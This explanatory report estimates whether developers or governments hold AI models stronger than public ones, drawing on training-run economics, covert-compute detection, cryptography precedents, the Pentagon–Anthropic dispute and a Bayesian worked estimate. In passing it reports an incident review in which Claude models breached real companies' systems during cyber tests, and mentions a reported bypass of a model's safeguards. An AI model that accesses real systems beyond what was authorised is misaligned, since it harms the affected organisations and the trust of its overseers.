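A longer run increases the first factor and reduces the second. The derivative with respect to *L* is

(1 − *gL*) × exp(*g*(*T* − *L*))

which is positive while *L* is below 1/*g* and negative above it. The yield is therefore greatest at *L* = 1/*g*. If *g* is 0.8 a year, the best length is 1.25 years, or 15 months.

The yield changes slowly near the best length and then falls away:

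| Length of run | Yield compared with a 15-month run, at *g* = 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 45% |
| 6 months | 73% |
| 15 months | 100% |
| 2 years | 88% |
| 3 years | 59% |
| 5 years | 20% |

A developer that secretly trained one model for five years would get a fifth of the effective computing power that the same money would have bought for a 15-month run ending on the same day.

Sevilla and colleagues estimated *g* at 0.82, with 0.28 from cheaper hardware and 0.54 from better methods, which gives a limit of 1.2 years. Waiting may also bring a larger budget, and including that effect shortens the limit to 6.5 months. In an addition from May 2026, they obtained 10.2 months for a developer that can buy new chips and add them during the run. In a separate update, Epoch AI assumed that methods improve threefold and hardware 1.35-fold each year. Then *g* is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.4, and the limit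 is 8.6 months, with a 90% range from 6.1 to 14.2.

### Objections to the limit

The main published challenge is *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a post written in a mentorship programme with Epoch AI researchers. It uses 95 past training runs to test whether developers face this trade-off. The runs used chips that had been on the market for two and a half years on average, which roughly doubled the cost of each calculation. Those developers would have gained little by starting later, since they weren't using the newest hardware anyway. New chips arrive every year or two, so a delay of a few months often brings no better hardware. A company can also reuse its chips for later runs, whereas the formula counts the whole purchase as a cost of a single model.

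Researchers connected with the open-source group EleutherAI also told the post's author that neither they nor others they knew planned runs this way. The author was more than 95% confident that the formula does not describe how developers chose the length of their runs.

Sevilla and colleagues had anticipated part of this. Their argument does not require developers to do the calculation, because those that train for much too long will lose out to competitors that don't. The evidence on run lengths also supports the limit better than it supports the reasoning behind it. The longest of the 95 runs lasted six months, which exceeds only the tightest version of the limit, 5.4 months at the time. The post's author accepts that the looser limits are plausible and suggests about six months as a rough maximum for runs before 2030. However, Epoch AI finds that training times for frontier models have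 grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and expects them to reach its limit of roughly nine months around 2027.

More seriously, the formula covers only a single run with fixed methods. A secret programme could train a model for six months, learn from it, and start another with better chips and methods, repeating this for as many years as its funding lasted. It could also continue training an old model with new techniques, as companies do with reinforcement learning. Nothing in the formula implies that such a programme would fall behind. But it would have to match the public leaders' spending and research while remaining secret, and its best model at any time would still be a recent one.

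The limit is therefore a good argument against a single model that has been in training since, say, 2021, but not against a lead of several months. A six-month training run already keeps a model from the public for six months, and the formula doesn't limit how long the developer can withhold it afterwards. During that wait, rivals can get more computing for the same money. On Epoch AI's assumptions, effective computing per dollar grows about fourfold a year. If a developer withholds a finished model for five months, a newcomer with the same budget can get 1.8 times as much effective computing, which the developer could offset with a modest lead in methods or money. After three years, the newcomer could get about 66 times as much.

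## Whether a government could hold a stronger model in secret

Governments can protect secrets in ways that companies can't. An intelligence agency can classify a project, pay for it from a budget that few legislators see in detail, and prosecute employees who describe it to a reporter. Some people therefore suspect that a government has the world's strongest AI model.

A government could be ahead of the public in three ways. It could train its own frontier model, get a company's model earlier or with fewer restrictions than ordinary customers do, or adapt a commercial model, for example by training it further on classified data. Using or adapting a company's model would normally leave the government level with that company. Only training its own would be likely to put it ahead of the companies too, and the public evidence for this is the weakest of the three.

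| Possibility | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Trains its own frontier model | No public evidence | No public evidence, though there is speculation about a military site in Beijing |
| Has early or less restricted access to company models | Confirmed | Companies must file public chatbots with the regulator before launch |
| Adapts commercial models | Confirmed | Reported, using an older open-weight model |

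### What the two governments are known to have

The most detailed public account of US government use of AI models comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. Claude Gov gives prompts a risk score but can't block requests, and Anthropic can't see the prompts or the scores. By January 2026 the terms of use for the Pentagon were looser than the commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations.

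Claude Gov is more permissive than the public Claude, but that doesn't make it more capable in general. The difference matters in sensitive fields. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access. It is unclear how much the government versions have been trained on classified material. Such training could teach a model about a particular foreign radar, but there is little reason to expect it to improve the model's mathematics.

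Anthropic also briefed senior officials at several agencies on Claude Mythos Preview before offering the model to anyone outside the company, and later gave government partners access. The court cites news reports from around April 2026 that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American signals intelligence, had begun deploying it. The public got a comparable model on 9 June, so the NSA was perhaps two months ahead in general ability, or 2.3 ECI points at the industry's recent rate of progress. The NSA's advantage in hacking lasted longer because filters blocked that ability in the public version.

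The US government still has limited knowledge of what the companies hold. The 30 days of early access requested in the June executive order correspond to 1.2 points, and a request that applies only before general release would not cover a model like Anthropic's Model 2. In August 2025, government testing before deployment was voluntary, as Acharya and Delaney noted, so the companies were probably keeping at least as much secret from the government as the government was keeping from them.

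Published proposals for a US government AI project treat it as something that does not yet exist. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) treats government control as a hypothetical scenario and says that current development is mainly in the private sector. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that the government would need a new data centre with security built in from the start. These proposals are only mild evidence against a secret project, because writers without access to classified information could easily miss one.

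There is less evidence about China. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) examines how the country's data centres and models connect to its military ambitions. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted one of Meta's early Llama models for military use. That model was far behind the frontier, and extra training on military dialogues would not have closed the gap. Since August 2023, Chinese companies have had to file public chatbots with the internet regulator before launch. This lets officials see them early, though the regulator is mainly concerned with what the chatbots say.

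A Chinese state project would also have to compete for scarce chips. The House Select Committee on China found that the country cannot make frontier chips at the scale it wants, and that its models lag as a result. China partly makes up the shortfall by smuggling chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the chips smuggled in through 2025 were equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power, which implies a total equivalent to roughly two million H100s. Some plans to use restricted chips have been quite open. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports on a Bloomberg investigation of projects that local authorities in Xinjiang and Qinghai had authorised.

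Stealing a model would cost less than training one. A state that stole an internal model's weights would get early access to the model and would need chips only to run it. Acharya and Delaney mention a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023, and a US government employee who accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025. Google said its security for Gemini 2.5 matched the second of five levels in a framework from RAND, a research organisation. The fifth level is meant to stop the most capable states. A state that succeeded would know exactly what one company was holding back, but the stolen model would be no stronger than the company's own.

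### Secret leads in cryptography

Governments have kept important discoveries secret before, and two of the best-documented cases come from cryptography. Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis, an engineer at Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, proposed in an internal report that they could do this without sharing a key first. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974.

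Academics soon made the same discoveries. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method equivalent to Williamson's. In 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published the method now known as RSA, which is very close to Cocks's. GCHQ disclosed its earlier work only in December 1997, a month after Ellis died.

GCHQ kept its discovery of public-key cryptography secret for 27 years, but its lead over public researchers was much shorter. Ellis's proposal came six years before Diffie and Hellman's paper, Cocks was four years ahead of the public, and Williamson was two years ahead. For the remaining two decades, the technique was public and GCHQ was hiding only its own earlier work. It also seems to have made little practical use of the discovery while it was ahead.

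The second lead was longer and more useful. In the early 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard, which the US government adopted in 1977. By 1974 IBM's designers knew about differential cryptanalysis. In this technique, an attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and uses the differences between the results to work out the key. The NSA also knew about it, and IBM agreed to keep it secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique around 1990, about 16 years later, and found that the standard resisted it surprisingly well. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, confirmed in 1994 that they had deliberately designed the cipher to resist it.

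Well before then, outsiders could tell that IBM and the NSA were keeping something secret, because they refused to explain how they had chosen the cipher's central tables. Many cryptographers suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness, but the designers had chosen the tables to make the cipher stronger.

These cases show that an agency can be years ahead of the best public researchers. They are a poor guide to how often that happens, because agencies may still be hiding other discoveries and have no reason to announce the many subjects in which they were never ahead.

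### How far the comparison with AI holds

GCHQ's discovery took three people, and Cocks reportedly worked out his method in one evening. Few academics studied cryptography in the 1970s, and intelligence agencies employed many of the best cryptographers. A frontier model takes hundreds of specialists to build, and most of them now work for companies that pay far more than a government can.

Cocks also needed no special equipment, whereas an AI programme has to buy chips from very few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. They think a secret factory could not produce frontier chips today. An agency would therefore have to order from existing suppliers,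 though it could disguise the order by using a contractor.

Matching a leading developer's spending would also take a large share of a government's intelligence budget. The United States spent about $106 billion on all intelligence, civilian and military, in the 2024 fiscal year. OpenAI's commitment to computing for 2026 was $50 billion, nearly half that amount. A state could easily afford one large training run, but final runs take only a small part of a developer's research budget. An agency that paid only for the final run would be relying on methods it had copied or bought.

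The comparison works better for a training method than for a finished model. OpenAI kept its use of reinforcement learning for reasoning secret, and rivals overlooked the method for months. A few government mathematicians could find an equally important method and keep it secret for years, as Cocks and Williamson did with public-key cryptography. They would still need a large number of chips to train a stronger model with it.

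The atomic bomb is a closer precedent in scale. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people and stayed secret from the public until August 1945, though not from the Soviet Union, which had spies inside it.

### Flyorov and the missing papers

Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist, inferred without help from spies that such a programme existed. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without being struck by anything. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, he went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response and no other new work on fission. The leading American and British specialists had stopped publishing on the subject, and Flyorov concluded that they were working on a bomb. In April he wrote to Stalin, urging him to build one. Soviet intelligence already had British documents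 on the project, so it is uncertain how much his letter influenced the decision to start a programme that autumn.

The inference worked because fission had been a busy field. Physicists had published nearly a hundred papers on it within a year of its discovery. Suppose Flyorov initially put the chance of a secret programme at 10%, and thought this silence was 90% likely if there was a programme and 2% likely if there wasn't. The likelihood ratio is 45, which raises his estimate to 83%. But the war had also moved many physicists to other work, such as radar. If that made silence 20% likely even without a secret programme, the ratio falls to 4.5 and his estimate rises only to 33%.

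Missing papers would reveal very little about AI today, because competition has already led companies to stop publishing their latest training methods. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training method.

Researchers' movements may be a better counterpart to papers. If dozens of well-known researchers left their companies and no new employer or project appeared, the pattern would be hard to explain commercially. One or two disappearances would mean little, since people take sabbaticals and found start-ups that stay quiet for a year. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements, and two of them include monitoring where researchers work.

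*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) suggests that outsiders should ask "What do they know that we don't?" if a government abruptly makes its AI policy more nationalistic or funds new private partnerships without explaining their purpose. This is reasonable, but outsiders should also consider ordinary explanations for such moves. In 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and threatened to compel Anthropic to serve the military. The export controls followed a reported method of bypassing the model's safeguards, and the threat arose from a contract dispute. Both moves would also fit a government that knew something alarming, but a secret programme isn't needed to explain either.

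### When a state reveals what it has

A government with a stronger model might also choose to reveal it to deter rivals. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) points out that some military capabilities work only while they are secret, but a rival won't be deterred by capabilities it doesn't know about. The paper introduces this problem with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks, but fails to tell the Americans in time, so the machine deters nobody.

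Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, develop this into an account of when states conceal a capability and when they reveal it during a long peacetime competition. Revealing a capability can bring political advantage, but it also helps the adversary prepare against it. They find that states are more likely to reveal a capability when it can potentially be duplicated and it is doubtful that the adversary could counter it. The first condition presumably matters because a state that can replace what it reveals has less to lose. According to *Conceal or Reveal?*, earlier scholars had mostly thought that states have few incentives to reveal such capabilities.

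Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, discuss the risk that a revealed technology will spread. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, notes that a state may reveal part of a capability to make rivals waste money on defences against something they only partly understand. A government's boast about its AI could therefore overstate or understate what it has.

Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, describes Green and Long's subject as clandestine weapons and sensors together with "associated hardware or software". This literature gets no closer than that to an AI model that is good at hacking, so basing a prediction about such a model on it would be a stretch. The literature does weaken the assumption that a state would always hide its best model, since an agency that wanted to deter a rival would have some reason to let the rival know about the model, perhaps privately.

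### What a covert project would have to hide

A secret training programme has to hide chips, electricity, buildings and staff. Most published research on detecting these assumes that an international agreement limits AI and that one side is trying to cheat. No such agreement exists, so its figures are estimates of what inspectors could do if governments gave them the power.

Chips are the easiest resource to count, but the counts still leave large gaps in who owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures, which trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.12 million are known only to be in China, and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners.

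A useful training run would fit easily into those gaps. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers a secret run of 10²⁷ operations, ten times California's threshold for a frontier model, spread over two years. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training usually achieves around 40% of that, so one chip would do about 2.5 × 10²² in two years. The run would therefore take about 40,000 chips, or 0.2% of the world's total.

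Electricity use is harder to disguise. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW), so 40,000 would need about 52 MW. It also says that reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state might generate the power secretly. The state could also mask the chips' power use by connecting them behind a large factory's electricity meter. According to the November study of grid monitoring, an American industrial site that uses 150 MW or more could conceal 20,000 chips drawing about 30 MW.

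A cheat could also split the chips among smaller sites, but then there are more sites to find. The same study estimates that fewer than a thousand American sites are large enough to hide 2,000 chips within a fifth of their normal load. Suppose there are exactly 1,000, and 20 of them hide 2,000 chips each. If inspectors visit *n* sites at random and recognise the chips whenever they see them, the chance that they miss all 20 is about

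(1 − *n*/1000)²⁰

With 140 inspections, the chance of missing every site is 0.86²⁰, or 5%, so the inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The study's two-year figure is a target for discovery, not an estimate of how long it would take. The study chose that target because a model trained in secret loses value as public models improve.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, mainly by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such images as an independent check on permits and company announcements. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a working site on the seabed might be completely hidden, but that satellite monitoring of shipyards and cable-laying vessels would probably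 detect it during construction. An ordinary industrial building is a much easier disguise, since trucks can deliver the equipment and staff can come and go without attracting attention.

Staff can talk about a secret model, or a foreign intelligence service can recruit them. This is probably the greatest danger to the secrecy of a large programme, because each additional researcher is another person who could reveal it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as highly feasible means of detection that would take less than a year to set up.

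The closest thing to an overall estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in a scenario where the United States and China agree to regulate AI together. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The group thinks that if China secretly used the other 1.5% to develop a military AI, China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the plan as assuming that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones.

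By today's count, 1.5% is about 300,000 chips. If a cheat could use them all together at the speed assumed above, they would complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in about three months. A covert project could therefore train a serious model, but it would struggle to stay ahead because everyone else would have about 65 times as many chips. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain.

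All of this concerns a state hiding computing from foreign inspectors. A government working on its own territory has an easier task, because it can build or rent a data centre openly and keep secret only what runs inside. Satellite images would show a large data centre but nothing to suggest it was unusual. Public counts of chips and power can put an upper limit on the size of a secret state programme, but they can't rule one out.

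### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic offers some evidence of what AI models the US military had in early 2026. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Dario Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for emergencies, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

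Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, but he gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase them out. On 4 March, after Hegseth had formally designated the company a risk, a senior Pentagon official wrote to Amodei about a possible contract, saying "we are very close here". By April, officials were discussing Mythos with the company.

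A department with a better model of its own, let alone one years ahead, would have had little reason to threaten Anthropic over Claude. It could have let the contract lapse and would not have needed six months to replace Claude. On the day of Hegseth's meeting, Anthropic's own staff were just starting to use an early version of Mythos Preview.

The evidence suggests that the Pentagon depends on AI companies in general more than on Anthropic. Hegseth said that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced a deal with it within days. The courts have also treated these models as important, but they haven't settled whether the designation was lawful. In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation, citing the military's need to secure "vital AI technology" in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States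 Department of War*. On 27 August, a California court ruled for Anthropic on a parallel designation under another law. The Washington court issued its final decision in favor of the Pentagon on 25 September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), and Anthropic has asked it to rehear the case.

A good reply is that a state may want both a secret model and a commercial one. A military needs an assistant that huge numbers of ordinary staff can use, and it couldn't give them a top-secret model without exposing it. The officials who negotiated with Anthropic also may not have known about every classified programme. The NSA's history supports this reply, since the agency understood differential cryptanalysis and still relied on IBM to design the national cipher.

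The reply weakens the evidence but doesn't cancel it. If a secret superior model would have made the Pentagon's behaviour half as likely, the likelihood ratio is 0.5, which would lower a 10% probability of such a model to about 5%.

The dispute also gives the government a reason to build its own model. MeriTalk reports that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that the military "needs full access" to Anthropic's models if they are part of its sensitive systems. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, argues that a company embedded in military systems can't expect to keep a private veto over lawful operations. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports the government's argument that Anthropic could manipulate its models to undermine the military's use of classified systems. The Californian court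 found that Anthropic has no access to a model once the Pentagon is running it. But officials who believe the government's argument would have the same worry about any supplier, and a state-trained model would remove that worry. So the events of 2026 make it less likely that the Pentagon had its own model in February and more likely that it will want one by, say, 2029.

### What silence from a classified programme is worth

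When a company goes quiet, outsiders can compare its silence with what it normally says and with what it would gain commercially by speaking. Classification removes both comparisons, because an agency says nothing whether or not it has an extraordinary model.

Suppose a small covert programme has a 5% chance each year of producing credible public evidence, such as a leak or a suspicious contract. A year without such evidence has a 95% probability if the programme exists and close to 100% if it doesn't, so an initial 10% estimate that it exists falls only to about 9.5%. A programme large enough to rival the leading companies should be harder to hide. If its chance of exposure were 30% a year, it would have a 34% chance of going three years without exposure, and the same initial estimate would fall to just under 4% after three such years.

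Long silence is therefore moderate evidence against a huge secret programme but almost no evidence against a small one, though a small one would have trouble getting ahead of the companies anyway. Outsiders have to base their estimates mainly on what a programme would need, such as chips and experienced researchers, and on how the government behaves towards its suppliers.

In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster proposes that a vast military complex under construction in the Chinese capital may conceal a data centre for advanced AI. He concedes that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that China would hide any evidence if it were committed to such a programme. He is right about that, so the lack of evidence doesn't refute his proposal. But his argument gives no reason to believe it either, because the same could be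 true of any large guarded site in the country.

Official answers are no more informative than silence. American agencies often respond to questions about classified work by saying that they can neither confirm nor deny it. They give this answer whether or not the work exists so that nobody can learn anything from it, which makes its likelihood ratio 1.

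## A worked estimate checked against a later disclosure

Before Anthropic disclosed Model 2 on 14 August 2026, outsiders could only estimate whether the company was using a model internally that was more capable than Mythos 5, and if so, by how much. The answer is now public, so this case can test the methods described so far, provided the estimate uses only material published by 13 August.

The question is about models that no customer could use, so it excludes Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic had released on 24 July. "More capable" here means better overall in Anthropic's own judgement. "In internal use" means that staff used the model for ordinary work, not only for testing.

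### Bayes' rule in odds form

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 75% equals odds of 3 to 1, because 0.75/0.25 = 3. Odds of *o* to 1 convert back to a probability of *o*/(1 + *o*). Bayes' rule gives the new odds after a piece of evidence arrives:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

An example with 100 hypothetical companies like Anthropic shows why the rule works. In it, 75 companies have a stronger internal model and 25 don't. If 40% of the first group and 20% of the second publish a certain kind of remark, then 30 companies with a stronger model publish it and 5 without one do. The odds that a company that published the remark has a stronger model are therefore 30 to 5, or 6 to 1, which is the original 3 to 1 multiplied by 2, the ratio of 40% to 20%.

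To combine several pieces of evidence, the outsider multiplies their ratios. Each ratio has to account for the evidence already included, or the same fact is counted twice.

### The starting odds

The old odds come from the steady-pipeline rule, which takes the chance of a stronger internal model to be the release lag divided by the interval between releases. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 42 days before its restricted release on 7 April, and Mythos 5 followed 63 days later. If that pattern were typical, the company would have a stronger model internally 42/63, or 67%, of the time. Measuring the lag to general sale instead gives 105 days, which is longer than the interval, so the share is 100%. Two releases are little evidence of a regular schedule, so an outsider might reasonably have settled on 75% (odds of 3 to 1), closer to the lower figure.

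### The evidence available that day

| Evidence public by 13 August | Chance if a stronger model existed | Chance if it didn't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 days had passed since the release of Mythos 5 | 50% | 40% | 1.25 |
| Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 at half the price of Fable 5 | 50% | 40% | 1.25 |
| Anthropic's July incident review mentioned a newer internal model | 40% | 20% | 2 |
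| An unreleased research version of Claude had improved a result in number theory | 20% | 10% | 2 |
| Anthropic had not announced a stronger model | 80% | 100% | 0.8 |

Sixty-five days was already longer than the gap between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, so a company keeping to the same schedule would have had a successor in use. But outsiders would also see a long wait if the successor had run into trouble, so the ratio stays close to 1.

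Opus 5 was the fourth model Anthropic had shipped in under two months, according to The Next Web's *Claude Opus 5 matches Fable on coding at half the price*. Better training methods could explain such a strong, cheap model, and they would improve a larger model too. Anthropic could also have distilled Opus 5 from something stronger, but Mythos 5 itself was available as a teacher, so again the ratio is small.

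The incident review is the most direct evidence. By itself, the description of the unnamed internal model as Anthropic's latest would justify a ratio only slightly above 1. But Anthropic also compared how the three models that had broken into real systems responded to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 carried on, Mythos 5 talked itself out of the correct conclusion, and the internal model stopped. Anthropic wrote that this was "consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately", though it wanted more testing before drawing conclusions. The remark makes most sense if the company regarded the internal model as the most advanced of the three.

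The number theory work was the failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis that still produced a better bound on a related problem. By 11 August, Yicai, the outlet 吕 writes for, had run a headline crediting 60 sub-agents with the record. Sixty agents working together use a lot of computing power, and a released model might have done as well with the same amount. The research version could also have been the model in the incident review. If they were different models, the ratio might be 3.

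To account for the missing announcement, the table uses a 20% chance that a company with a stronger model would have announced it by then, and a 0% chance for a company without one.

Some apparent hints should be given a ratio of 1. According to Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026), the company called Opus 5 its "most capable generally available model for scientific research". Mythos 5, a better model, was already publicly known, so Anthropic would have needed the qualification "generally available" whether or not it had a further model.

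The combined ratio is 1.25 × 1.25 × 2 × 2 × 0.8 = 5. This raises the odds from 3:1 to 15:1, a probability of 94%.

These ratios are judgements, and nobody has measured them. Anyone who assigns them today also knows how the case came out, and hindsight probably makes the hints look stronger than they did in August. So it is worth checking how much the answer depends on them:

| Starting probability | Combined ratio of 2 | Combined ratio of 5 | Combined ratio of 10 |
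|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 83% | 91% |
| 75% | 86% | 94% | 97% |
| 90% | 95% | 98% | 99% |

A sceptical reader and a credulous reader who both start at 75% end up 11 percentage points apart after weighing the evidence, but both would have concluded that the developer probably had a stronger unreleased model.

To estimate the size of the gap, the outsider could convert past lags of three to seven months into ECI points at 14 points a year, which gives 3.5 to 8 points.

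### What Anthropic disclosed

The next day Anthropic confirmed that Model 2 existed and that staff used it heavily, so the answer to whether it had a stronger unreleased model was yes, but only narrowly. *making sense of the misalignment risk model* quotes Anthropic's assessment that Model 2 was better than Mythos 5 in some areas, worse in others, and "overall slightly more capable". If the outsider had asked whether Anthropic had a model that was better in every area, the answer would have been no.

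The estimate of the gap was too high. Model 2 led Mythos 5 by about 1.5 points on Anthropic's version of the index, less than half the lowest figure in the estimated range.

A mismatch between the two scales can't explain the error. The scales are separate, and Anthropic revised the Mythos Preview system card a day after publishing it to distinguish its "internal fork" of the ECI from the public leaderboard. But they have stayed close. The first Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on both. Fable 5 scores 162.5 on Epoch AI's scale, and the figure circulating for Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, is 161.3 on Anthropic's. Those are gains of 32.5 and 31.3 points, so one Anthropic point is worth about 1.04 of Epoch AI's. At that rate, Model 2's lead becomes 1.6 points.

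The lag is the more likely source of the error. The range of three to seven months is based on how long customers waited for certain past models, but the outsider had better information about this one. In its June system card, Anthropic had called Mythos 5 the most capable model it had trained. Anthropic's internal lead over Mythos 5 was therefore zero when the model was released on 9 June, and by 13 August the company had had 65 days to build a new lead. At 14 points a year, that lead would be 2.5 points. The Risk Report covers only the period to 15 July, 36 days after the release, for which the same calculation gives 1.4 points.

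That is almost exactly the disclosed figure, and some of the agreement must be luck. Progress comes in steps, and the error range on 1.5 points includes zero. A model nearly finished in June could have arrived a week later with a lead of ten points. Still, a dated statement from the developer about its best model should replace an average taken from other models.

The June system card gave another reason to think the next step might be small. Anthropic had found Mythos 5 "only modestly above" Mythos Preview on cybersecurity tasks. Large jumps tend to come with a new generation of models, and nothing public in August suggested that Anthropic had pretrained one since the spring.

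On CoBench, Anthropic's test built from its own research problems, Model 2's lead of 12.5 percentage points looks much closer to what the outsider expected, but the choice of problems magnifies that lead. Mowshowitz explains that in each problem a model must find the root cause of something Anthropic's staff had already solved, and that the company left out problems Mythos Preview could do reliably. If it removed as many problems as it kept, and Mythos 5 and Model 2 would both have solved all the removed ones, Mythos 5 would score 75% on the full set and Model 2 81%, half the published difference. Model 2 was a substantial improvement on Anthropic's hardest research problems but may have been only a modest one on its ordinary problems.

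### Counting one source several times

Three common errors would have changed these results, and each is easy to make with the evidence from that fortnight.

Within days of Anthropic's incident review, an outsider could have read about it in Willison (2026), CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026), and Tarre's *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (2026). All four relied on Anthropic's own post. If the outsider gave each report a separate ratio of 2, the combined ratio would rise from 5 to 5 × 2⁴, or 80, and the odds would become 240 to 1, a probability of 99.6%.

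The conclusion is still correct, which makes the error hard to notice. But at 94% the outsider expects to be wrong once in 16 such cases, and at 99.6% once in 241. Four journalists summarising one web page can't justify that much extra confidence. A simple check is to imagine that the original post had never appeared. None of the four articles would exist, so together they contribute a likelihood ratio of 1.

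### Treating silence as absence

Another reader might have reasoned that a company preparing to sell its shares would boast about a stronger model, and so put the chance of silence at only 10% if the model existed. Replacing 0.8 with 0.1 cuts the combined ratio to 0.625. The odds fall to 1.9 to 1, or 65%, which is below the starting point despite two separate mentions of unreleased models.

Anthropic's record didn't support that assumption. It had kept Mythos Preview to itself that spring until a draft announcement leaked. Model 2 was in heavy use by 15 July and stayed unannounced for another 30 days.

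Unanswered questions are no better as evidence. On 10 August Representative Greg Casar led a demand for information about the security incidents. His office complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic had still not fully answered which models the reviewed test runs covered. Companies leave such questions open on legal advice or to protect their plans, whether or not the full answer would be interesting.

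A company's silence is informative when it has committed to disclosure, as Anthropic had with its regular Risk Reports. Anthropic said in the February report that these reports go beyond the system cards for released models. Suppose the August report had included no model above Mythos 5, and that this omission had a 15% chance if Anthropic was using such a model internally. The odds of internal use would then have fallen from 15:1 to 2.25:1, or a 69% probability. The omission would have been much stronger evidence against such a model than the lack of a press release.

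### Treating one strength as general strength

An outsider could also have overestimated the size of the gap from the number theory result, because such a large improvement on a known bound looks like the work of a new generation of models. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was about 13 ECI points, and assuming a similar step would have overestimated Model 2's lead more than eightfold.

The outsider could have taken the mathematics into account by assigning a 10% chance to a step of 13 points and a 90% chance to the 2.5 points calculated from the June statement. The expected gap would then be 0.1 × 13 + 0.9 × 2.5, or about 3.6 points, which is still too high but less than a third of the naive figure.

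Opus 5 shows the same problem with ordinary benchmarks. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5 with efficiency, safety improvements* (2026) reports that it beat Fable 5 on eight of the 13 tests in Anthropic's comparison. If the models were equally good and each test were a coin toss, Opus 5 would have a 29% chance of winning at least eight. In *Claude Opus 5*, a review of the model's system card, Mowshowitz judged it comparable to Mythos 5 on many evaluations but weaker at attacking computer systems, partly because Anthropic had avoided training it for that. Opus 5 would therefore have ranked first by number of tests won but well behind on hacking.

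### Questions that later events can settle

A usable forecasting question needs a deadline, a measure, a named source to settle it, and a rule for what happens if that source never appears. "Does Anthropic have something better?" has none of these, so two people can read the same disclosure and both claim to have been right. The questions below start from the situation on 5 December 2026, and the forecasts are rough judgements, like the ratios above.

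| Question | Deadline | What decides it | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Anthropic describe an unreleased model as more capable overall than every model it had on general sale at the coverage date? | 31 March 2027 | Its next Risk Report; "no" if none appears | 80% |
| Will that model lead the best one on general sale by at least 5 points on Anthropic's own index? | 31 March 2027 | Scores in the same report; void if it contains none | 55% |
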